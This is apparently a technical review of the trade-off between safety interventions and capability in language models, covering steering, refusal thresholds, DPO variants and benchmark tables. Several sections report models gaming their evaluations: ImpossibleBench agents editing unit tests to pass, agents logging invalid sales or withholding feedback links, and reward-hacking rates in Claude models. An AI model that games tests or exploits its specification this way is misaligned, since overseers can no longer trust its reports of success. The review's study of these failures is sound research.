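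| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Rate, starting from 50% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Rate, starting from 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 83% | 64% | 40% |

The first unit of steering strength removes nearly half of the unwanted behaviour in the model that starts at 50%, but less than 2 percentage points in the model that starts at 99%. In the second model, the fifth unit removes 24 points. A tester who tried only weak steering would conclude that the second model barely responds.

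Random mixing helps here. Sending a random 16% of requests to the second model at strength 5, and the rest to the unmodified model, has a relative cost of 4 and leaves a rate of just under 90%. Steering every request at strength 2 has the same relative cost but leaves a rate of 93%.

The odds form also implies that if steering cuts two models' odds of unsafe behaviour at the same rate and reduces their capability equally, the model that is safer by default stays safer at every level of capability loss. The ranking can reverse only if the model that is less safe by default gains more safety for each unit of capability lost.

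### One angle for any small intervention

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats safety and capability as directions in a model's activation space. Let $v$ be the direction that increases safety, $w$ the direction that increases a capability score fastest, and $\alpha$ the angle between them. An intervention shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$, whose length can't exceed $B$. This limit stands in for the penalty that post-training often places on moving too far from the original model. The safety gain $\Delta S$ is the component of $\delta$ along $v$, and the capability change $\Delta C$ is the component along $w$, which is negative when capability falls.

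The best safety gain for a given $\Delta C$ follows from Pythagoras. Changing capability by $\Delta C$ uses that much length along $w$ and leaves $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$ for directions at right angles to it. The safety direction has a component of $\cos\alpha$ along $w$ and $\sin\alpha$ at right angles to $w$. Spending all the remaining length on the right-angled part gives

$$\Delta S = \Delta C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}.$$

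This curve is part of an ellipse, and each point on it can be reached by some shift. The values below are for $B = 1$ and $\cos\alpha = -0.6$, which makes $\alpha$ about 127 degrees.

| Capability cost | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

So the intervention can achieve 80% of the attainable safety gain without losing any capability, even though safety and capability conflict. It does this by moving at right angles to the capability direction instead of straight along the safety direction. Giving up capability then adds safety, at first by 0.6 units per unit of capability lost. This rate falls to zero when the capability loss reaches 0.6, and any intervention that loses more is dominated.

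### When the angle is zero

Young describes the trade-off at $\alpha = 0$ as "linear and unavoidable", and says that any safety gain there reduces capability by nearly the same amount. The formula gives the opposite result. With $\cos\alpha = 1$ and $\sin\alpha = 0$, it reduces to $\Delta S = \Delta C$, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict only when $\alpha$ is obtuse, and a safety gain reduces capability by the same amount at $\alpha = 180°$, where $\Delta S = -\Delta C$.

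At $\alpha = 0$, the link between safety and capability is unavoidable, so an intervention that had to keep capability exactly constant couldn't improve safety. But a frontier test limits only how far capability may fall, so it would allow the full safety gain.

The mistake probably comes from a change in what the safety direction $v$ means. The paper's discussion uses the example of chemistry knowledge that can also be used to make dangerous compounds. If $v$ pointed towards dangerous content, making the model safer would mean moving against $v$, and $\alpha = 0$ would be the worst case. But the formula counts movement along $v$ as a safety gain. Young also derives a "negative tax", in which improving a capability adds to safety because the two directions agree. That result fits the formula and contradicts the discussion.

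The same problem affects the paper's main summary number. The tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space of all the capability directions. With one capability,

$$\tau = \cos^2\alpha,$$

and the safety gain available with capability held exactly constant is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Squaring removes the sign, as the table shows for $B = 1$.

| $\cos\alpha$ | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
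|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate $\tau$ | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Safety gain, capability constant | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Greatest safety gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability change at that gain | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +1 |

Models with $\cos\alpha = 0.6$ and $\cos\alpha = -0.6$ both have a tax rate of 0.36, but at the greatest safety gain the first becomes more capable and the second loses 0.6 units of capability. Anyone who measures these angles should therefore report the signed cosine for each capability.

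A similar difficulty arises with two safety goals, such as refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. Young argues that holding a capability constant can improve the trade-off between two goals if pursuing one raises that capability and pursuing the other lowers it. Suppose the two safety directions are at right angles and have cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with the capability. The greatest equal gain on both goals is then 0.71, whether or not capability is held constant. Holding it constant can't increase this gain, because a constraint only removes options. Young's figure nevertheless rises from 0.71 to 0.88, because Young divides each gain by the most that goal could achieve alone, and the constraint lowers that maximum from 1 to 0.8.

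Young also acknowledges that the model assumes that safety and capability are linear directions, that the intervention is small and that averages are what matter, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for the worst case. The model fits several earlier findings, including those on weight averaging, but Young doesn't count these as evidence because any theory that ranges smoothly from full conflict to independence would fit them too.

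The two theories fit together fairly well. Young keeps only effects that are linear in the size of the shift, and Wolf and colleagues assume that the linear effect on capability averages out. With both effects, a shift of length $r$ straight along the safety direction changes capability by roughly

$$\Delta C \approx r\cos\alpha - hr^2.$$

If $\cos\alpha$ is close to zero, this gives the square-root rule. If the angle is obtuse, the first reductions lower capability in proportion to their size. If it is acute, capability rises at first and falls only when the steering gets stronger.

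### Training away from capability directions

Some training methods try to take only the safety gain that costs no capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes one called OGPSA. The researchers compute gradients (the directions in weight space that change a loss fastest) on small sets of examples of helpfulness and truthfulness. At each step of safety training, they subtract the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies in the space of those reference gradients:

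$$\tilde g = g - Q(Q^\top g),$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. To first order, the update then leaves the reference losses unchanged. This is the constant-capability case of Young's formula, except that the vectors are weight changes instead of activations.

The table gives results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA measures factual accuracy, and IFEval measures instruction following. Higher scores are better on all three.

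| Model | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as supplied | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.7 | 0.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama, DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 3.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as supplied | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 63.6 | 1.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 3.4 | 63.4 |

The Llama results look much as the geometry predicts. Projection lowered safety by about 12 points and recovered most of the lost instruction following. On Qwen2.5 it improved safety as well. The one-step formula can't explain this, because removing part of the gradient should reduce the safety gain when the step has a fixed budget. Training takes many steps, so the formula is at best a rough guide to the final result.

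The method protects only what the reference examples cover. On Qwen2.5, using the helpfulness examples alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.9, while using the truthfulness examples alone brought it to 3.2. The directions also change during training, and computing them only once left the score at 1.5, no better than ordinary DPO. This supports Young's warning that the angles may change under large interventions.

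OGPSA removes the overlap between safety and capability gradients, whether that overlap is harmful or helpful. PCGrad, an older method, projects gradients only when they conflict, so it keeps the helpful overlap. Cai, Wen and colleagues used PCGrad as a baseline for safety training in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026). For Llama 3.1 8B, PCGrad raised average capability after training from 36.8 to 59.7 and lowered average safety by less than a point. For Qwen2.5 7B, it raised capability from 49.9 to 74.1, but safety fell from 88.7 to 77.0.

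Their own method comes closest to predicting an alignment tax before training. They scored each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) by multiplying two quantities: the signed angle between its safety and capability gradients, and how much switching the head off affected capability compared with safety. They then sorted the heads into four equal groups, trained one group at a time on the same safety data, and measured the capability lost per unit of safety gained.

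Higher scores went with larger capability losses, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95. Each correlation is based on only four points, so even 0.95 is at the edge of statistical significance, although three model families showed the same tendency. In Qwen2.5, training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads left average capability at 73.3, compared with 54.8 for the highest-scoring quarter, and also produced slightly better safety. The gradient angle alone did not predict the losses well. Cai and colleagues measured angles between weight gradients, so this isn't a direct test of $\tau$, but it counts against the idea that one angle is enough to predict the loss.

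### Does the tax shrink in larger models?

Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with $d$, the number of dimensions in a model's activations. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features have to overlap a little. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a squared cosine of $1/d$ on average. If $m'$ capabilities have no real connection to safety, then

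$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d},$$

where $\tau_0$ is the overlap that comes from the tasks themselves and remains at any size. Young's example of such an overlap is persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation.

The accidental part may not matter much. With 100 unrelated capabilities and $\tau_0 = 0$, the tax rate would be about 0.10 at a width of 1,024 and 0.01 at 8,192, so the safety gain at constant capability would rise from 95% of the budget to 99%. Random directions are as likely to agree as to conflict, so about half of the accidental overlaps would help. If the number of capabilities grew in proportion to the width, the accidental part wouldn't shrink.

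Young proposes to test this by plotting the tax rate for each task against model width. A falling rate would indicate accidental overlap, and a plateau would indicate lasting overlap, though because of the squaring it could also mean a lasting benefit. Nobody appears to have run this test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found no paper that directly measured how the burden of reaching a fixed safety target changes with model size. Canale then measured one kind of burden, the training compute needed, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took about the same compute at every size, but the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew roughly with the square root of model size. Neither result shows how much capability the models lost through the corrections.

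Some indirect evidence suggests that the tax falls as models get larger. According to Canale's review, training on human feedback reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters and improved models with 13 and 52 billion. But $\tau$ is a squared cosine and can't be negative, so it could describe the shrinking loss but not the change to a gain. In the OGPSA experiments, ordinary DPO lowered IFEval scores by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is consistent with a falling tax. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with no such trend. The safety gains also differed between sizes, so neither series shows how the loss for a given safety gain changes with model size.

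*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) found that the correlation between scores on a commonsense reasoning test and a truthfulness test changed sign in base models, which have had no safety training. Across eight Pythia models, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, with a correlation of −0.99. In larger models from several other families, the two scores rose together. The change happened at sizes ranging from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and families trained on curated data showed no conflict between the scores at any size tested. Dividing both scores by model width made the correlation positive in all five families Amin checked, but Amin notes that dividing both by the same growing number can itself create a positive correlation.

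A proper test of Young's prediction would need models that differ in width but share their training data. Researchers would measure the signed angles before safety training, then train each model to the same level of safety and compare how much capability each one lost.

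## How instructions, thresholds, steering and training trace the curve

A tester can vary the wording of an instruction, the confidence a model needs before it answers, the strength of a steering vector or the length of a training run. The same model can have a steep curve under one kind of intervention and an almost flat one under another.

### Instructions

Instructions have no natural scale of strength, so testers write several versions and order them by strictness. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this for coding models that cheat on tests. It takes short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then changes the unit tests, the small checks that decide whether code works. In the "one-off" version of the tests, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers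 for the same input. A model can pass either version only by cheating, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

All four prompts for the puzzles told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass all the tests, and the next left that out. The third asked the model to point out faulty tests and said that correct code mattered more than passing. The strictest told it to stop when it found a faulty test and not to shape its code around the tests.

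OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on the conflicting puzzles at similar rates, both above 85%, with either of the two looser prompts. The strictest prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%.

Performance on the original, solvable problems showed no statistically significant difference between prompts, so the curve drops almost straight down at zero capability loss. But the impossible set had only 103 puzzles, and if the solvable set was about as large, the comparison could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

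Strict wording did much less on the larger software tasks than on the puzzles. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, moving from a loose prompt to a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. On the one-off version, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks despite the strict prompt, compared with 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

Letting the models stop and ask for help worked better for some of them. Zhong and colleagues told each model that if it found an error in the task, it should submit a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the attempt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

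They also tested letting models resubmit after a failure. Averaged over all the models, this raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Disallowing resubmission would therefore lower the cheating rate by 5 points and the pass rate by 3, which is a poor tradeoff compared with giving models the option to stop.

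Telling a model not to cheat can coincide with more cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of tests on Anthropic's models, reports cheating rates with and without such an instruction. On impossible coding problems, the instruction lowered the rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the rate for Mythos Preview fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, while the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. The rise could be chance. Even a real increase wouldn't move the frontier, because leaving the instruction out is always an allowed setting.

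### Thresholds for declining to answer

The option to stop works like a crude threshold: the model goes on with a task only if the task seems sound. For factual questions a tester can set the threshold more finely. Suppose that a model gives each question $x$ a confidence $s(x)$ and answers only if $s(x) \ge t$. The share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers are

$$\kappa(t) = P(s(x) \ge t), \qquad r(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge t).$$

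Plotting the error rate $r$ against coverage $\kappa$ gives a risk-coverage curve. At the right-hand end, the model answers every question. Raising the confidence threshold $t$ moves the model left along the curve, and the error rate among its answers falls if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the curve is flat, and the model withholds the same proportion of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

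We can plot this intervention on the same axes as the others by counting wrong answers per 100 questions as the unwanted behaviour and lost right answers as the capability loss. Suppose model P is confident on half the questions and gets 96% of those right, and gets 24% of the rest right. Model Q is equally confident on every question and gets 70% right.

| Invented model | Right, answering all | Wrong, answering all | Right, after losing 12 | Wrong, after losing 12 |
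|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | 48 | 2 |
| Q | 70 | 30 | 58 | 25 |

Q is better on both measures by default. But P can avoid nearly all its errors by declining the questions where its confidence is low, while Q can only decline at random.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on the factual questions in SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

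These figures give one point per model, so they don't settle which model has the better curve. If o4-mini's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, a threshold could remove every error without lowering its 24% accuracy. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, a threshold that cut its errors to 26% would also cut its accuracy to about 8%. The actual result is presumably somewhere between, and without a sweep of thresholds nobody can tell how much of the newer model's advantage comes from declining more often.

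The scoring rule affects where a model sits by default. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and declining scores 0, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. A penalty of 3 points makes answering worthwhile above 75%. Ordinary accuracy has $k = 0$, so even a wild guess is worth making, and a developer who tunes a model for accuracy pushes it towards answering everything.

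No threshold can remove errors that the model makes with full confidence. If 5% of its most confident answers are wrong, the error rate among its answers stays near 5% however high the threshold is set, until the model stops answering altogether.

### Steering during use

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early attempt to trace a steering curve, turned 29 features related to social bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could shift the model's answers with little effect on its general ability, while strong steering damaged that ability. Some features also changed kinds of bias they had no obvious connection to. The most useful was a neutrality feature, which reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse, and a tester who tried only features named after a particular bias would have missed it.

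Other early results were less encouraging. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more harmless prompts and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. Later work on bias did better by tuning each vector separately. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues) used eight vectors, one for each type of social bias, and tuned them on a bias test called BBQ. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, and the vectors beat prompting. Because the gain was largest on BBQ, the test used for tuning, a frontier measured only on BBQ would probably have looked too good.

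Increasing the strength of steering can eventually reverse its effect, although the theory of Wolf and colleagues predicts that the effect levels off. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the target trait became more visible at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For these behaviours, any strength past the peak therefore gave less of the trait and worse text than the peak itself. The study added behaviours, but a tester who suppresses one should expect the same problem, since incoherent text expresses no trait clearly.

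The distance between the examples used to make a vector did not predict how well it steered, so it offers no shortcut for choosing vectors. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using more examples did help in a test with a vegan persona, where vectors made from larger datasets kept working at higher strengths. The curve therefore depends partly on how much data the tester collected for the vector.

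### Steering during training

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination. They compute each vector by taking the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. Subtracting the vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait.

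Trainers can also use the same vector during training, in a method called preventative steering. They *add* the unwanted trait's vector while fine-tuning the model, then remove it before deployment. If the training data push the model towards hallucinating, for example, the vector already supplies that push, so the weights don't have to change to produce it and the model learns less of the trait.

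In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They taught the model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, using 20 question-and-answer versions of each, which also made it hallucinate more. They then increased the strength of each method until the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

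| Model | Strength | Accuracy on new facts | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% | – |
| Steering during use | 2.0 | 37% | large loss |
| Steering during training | 1.25 | 79% | little or none |

At the same hallucination score, steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 points when applied during use and by 14 points when applied during training. It was right to compare the methods at matched results, because a steering strength of 1 in training is not comparable to a strength of 1 in use.

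A more recent audit found much weaker suppression. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and varied the strength of preventative steering from 0 to 3. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above on every model even at full strength. MMLU never varied by more than 2.1 points within a sweep, so this curve was nearly flat: it cost almost nothing and achieved little against its target. (It did change how often the models complied with harmful requests, which an MMLU score would not have revealed.)

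The two studies used the same kind of vector and shared a model, but Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one. One study's training data taught true facts, and the other's taught the bad trait directly. Either difference could explain the gap between their results. A tester who tried only the single-layer version would reasonably conclude that preventative steering hardly works.

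Tang and colleagues could not compare steering during use with steering during training (preventative steering) at equal levels of the trait, because the models they used for each had different starting levels. They steered the original models during use, and those models showed the traits 4% to 34% of the time before steering. They used preventative steering on models that showed the traits 89% to 100% of the time after fine-tuning. Steering during use brought the traits below 6%, mostly with little loss of coherence, but from a much lower starting level.

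Inoculation prompting is an alternative to preventative steering that needs no access to activations during training. The trainer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then drops the instruction afterwards. Aansh Samyani compared the two methods in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*. One test trained a small Gemma model on maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct, which could teach the model to agree with whatever the user said. Preventative steering left the model less sycophantic than inoculation did, with no loss of mathematical ability.

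Both methods also removed all the measured misalignment in two other tests, but those results give little evidence about which method is better. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the rates without either method were only 1.4% and 2.6%, and they came from eight questions. When the default rate is that low, nearly any intervention will seem to remove all the misalignment.

### Checkpoints and blended weights

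Training also produces a series of settings, because a developer can save checkpoints along the way and test each one. Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give less weight to power as a value, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, and saved six checkpoints from each run. In the table, gain is the average shift in the intended direction, on a scale where judgements run from −1 to 1. Coupling measures how strongly the shifts in ten values move together across the test cases, so a lower figure means the training changed each value more independently.

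| Training step | DPO gain | DPO coupling | Supervised gain | Supervised coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

The last DPO checkpoint is worse than the one at step 120 on both measures, so someone who tested only the finished model would have underrated the method. Within the DPO run, the checkpoints at steps 40, 120 and 240 are undominated. When the two runs are pooled, supervised fine-tuning at step 120 dominates DPO at step 40, with higher gain and less coupling. DPO had the higher gain at every step, although the paper's discussion states at one point that supervised fine-tuning did.

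Coupling, which Chen and Shen call a tax, does not measure lost capability. A model could score badly on it while keeping every skill, or score well after losing many. The figures are also noisy. In the paper's prompt experiments, the standard deviation of the coupling score was 0.01 to 0.02, larger than the difference between the DPO checkpoints at steps 120 and 240. A single run gives the curve for only one set of data and training settings.

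Blending weights fills in the space between the start and end of a run without further training. The blend that Lin and colleagues first tested used one ratio, $\alpha$, for the entire model. They then divided the model into $K$ groups of layers and gave each its own ratio:

$$\theta_\alpha^{(k)} = (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{(k)} + \alpha_k\,\theta^{(k)}, \qquad k = 1, \ldots, K.$$

They chose the ratios to get the highest reward while holding the overall alignment tax steady. This improved the frontier across several benchmarks, on both a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and Mistral-7B. The simpler blend is the case where all the ratios are equal, so the true frontier of the larger family can't be worse, although the measured frontier can be, because $K$ ratios take much more searching than one.

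### Agents that pursue a score

Misconduct is sometimes the quickest way for an agent to reach its goal. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which this conflict arises. Agents earned reward by achieving goals in the story, and labels on the scenes recorded conduct such as deception, physical harm and the pursuit of power. The researchers found some tension between reward and ethical conduct, and tried to improve the trade-off by steering agents towards less harmful actions.

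Plotting reward against harm gives a curve, but reward is hard to interpret as capability. If a game rewards theft, an agent that stops stealing loses reward without becoming less capable. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem by measuring cheating on impossible tasks and capability on solvable ones.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents a more recent suite that covers a wider range of work. In each of its eight settings, a model can score well by doing something its designers didn't want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent can withhold the feedback link from angry customers. Grok 4 exploited the settings most often, and the Claude models did so least often.

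One of the paper's two interventions was an instruction that named the specific exploit and forbade it. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect on coding problems with a faulty test. The paper notes that real developers don't know every exploit in advance, so their instructions would probably work less well.

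The other intervention allowed the model to skip or abandon an impossible task. It sharply reduced exploits by OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on the others or made them slightly worse. Results also varied by task. When a data-entry job included an empty file, the option reduced fabricated answers to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The differences between models broadly agree with *ImpossibleBench*, where the option to stop helped OpenAI's models far more than Claude Opus 4.1. The experiments did not measure whether these reductions came with a loss of useful work.

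Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after further reasoning training, mostly by reinforcement learning. The later models' exploit rates were 32% to 170% higher in relative terms, partly because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough through the harder tasks to cheat. An intervention that only made an agent less competent could therefore look like a safety improvement.

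More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Lowering reasoning effort is therefore a possible intervention, but not a very promising one.

### One model, several frontiers

Adding an intervention to the family can lower one model's frontier much more than another's, so the choice of family can decide the ranking.

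Models cheated in different ways on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. More than 79% of Claude Opus 4.1's cheating consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each for more than 14% of their cheating, so at least 42% of it involved something other than editing the tests. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective for Opus 4.1, and it preserved legitimate performance, which hiding the tests had reduced. The last row of the table is a rough estimate from these shares of cheating, and it assumes that a model doesn't switch to another method when its edits are blocked.

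| Added to the strict prompt | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Option to stop | 9% | 12% | much smaller fall |
| Read-only tests (estimate) | at least 23% | at least 21% | at most 11% |

With the strict prompt alone, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and o3 get nearly the same results. A tester who could only give the models the option to stop would call Opus 4.1 hard to correct, and one who could only lock the tests would probably say the same of GPT-5 and o3. All three look fairly correctable when both interventions are available.

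Neither prompting nor steering works better for every behaviour. Bas and Novak found that steering slightly beat prompting in Llama 3.1 8B for personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 to 69.4), but prompting did much better for imitating public figures (89.1 to 51.4). *Mind the coherence gap* compared an automatic feature-steering tool with plain prompts on two Llama models and found prompting more reliable, while Siddique and colleagues' results on social bias favoured steering. A family of interventions that includes only one of the two will therefore be weak for some behaviours.

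Testing every model at the same few steering strengths may underestimate what steering can do, especially in large models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that the range of strengths that changes a model's answers without breaking it was smaller in larger models, so a few widely spaced strengths could all miss it.

Allowing a very broad family of interventions makes models hard to compare. If testers may retrain each model for as long as they like, on any data, they can probably teach most capable models to behave well on the test, and the remaining differences will reflect the training recipe more than the model. A low rate of bad behaviour under one intervention shows that the model can be corrected that way, but even if the rate stays high under every intervention tried, an untried one might still work.

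## How the capability cost is measured

The shape of a frontier also depends on what the tester counts as a cost. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models towards and away from traits such as self-awareness, then measured how often jailbreaks worked. Steering Qwen2.5-14B away from self-awareness lowered the average success rate of seven kinds of attack from 9.0% to about 3.4%. The table shows how the same steering affected scores on four capability benchmarks.

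| Benchmark | Ability tested | Before steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge | 77.9 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 86.6 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 90.3 | −3.0 |
| TriviaQA | recalling facts | 62.5 | −9.5 |

A tester who used only MMLU would report a safety gain with no loss of capability, while one who used TriviaQA would report a loss of nearly ten points. The gap may arise because recognising the right answer among four options is easier than producing it unaided.

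### Loss on ordinary text

Cross-entropy loss uses every token in a passage, so it detects broad damage with little noise. Its weakness is that it averages. Suppose that arithmetic makes up 1% of the tokens in a test set, and an intervention cuts the probability of the right token there from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss rises by only

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.022.$$

Lowering the probability of the correct token by about 2% everywhere would raise the loss by the same amount. Few users would notice that change, whereas the first model can no longer do arithmetic. Reporting the loss separately for maths, code and other kinds of text would show the difference.

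Loss can also rise because of the intended change itself. A model that has become less likely to write abuse will predict abusive text worse, so its loss on a general sample of web pages rises even if it has lost no useful ability. The tester should therefore measure loss on text that doesn't contain the unwanted behaviour. If the models being compared split text into tokens differently, the tester should also use loss per character or byte, because their losses per token aren't comparable.

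### Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

A benchmark with checkable answers tests abilities that people want, but the score depends on how the model has to answer. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with a prompt that asked for the behaviour. Auto Steer is a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into changes to a model's sparse-autoencoder features. The study used 14 descriptions, such as "humorous" and "concise", and had two Llama models reason through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored the behaviour out of 5.

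| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. On the smaller model, steering towards "educational" answers cut accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing, while steering towards "concise" ones left it at 60.8%. Sprejer and colleagues also marked a response as wrong if it lacked a properly labelled final answer, so the fall in accuracy includes both lost knowledge and failure to finish the answer in the required form. Both are problems for a user, but a tester who only compared the probabilities of the four options, without having the model write anything, could miss the second.

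The study's main limit is that Auto Steer produced one set of changes for each description and the researchers tested it at one strength, so there is only one measurement for each model and behaviour. Weaker steering might have given a much better trade-off. If the square-root rule from Wolf and colleagues' theory held here, halving the strength on the smaller model would halve the behaviour gain (from 0.56 to 0.28 points) but cut the accuracy loss by three quarters (from 17.8 to 4.5 points). The gain would still be larger than the prompt's 0.20. The rule may well fail for this tool, but without tests at several strengths, the paper has little basis for concluding that the trade-off is "fundamental".

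Tests of longer reasoning can reveal a different kind of loss. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained models to reason, which made them less safe, and then gave them safety training. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09% after training on SafeChain, a dataset of safe responses that include reasoning, and by 30.91% after training on DirectRefusal, which teaches the model to refuse outright. DirectRefusal also restored more safety, so these figures don't show which dataset would reduce accuracy less for the same amount of safety.

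Several groups have since tried to reduce this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a model on safety examples it wrote itself, using steering to bring out refusals, instead of on examples from a larger model. On Qwen3-0.6B, this produced a safer model than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. The large losses that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be due in large part to their training data, although a result on such a small model is limited evidence about larger ones.

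*SAVeR²* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, counts only lost reasoning performance as the safety tax. By this definition, a model that reasons as well as before has a safety tax of zero, even if it recalls fewer facts or refuses more harmless requests.

### Refusing harmless requests

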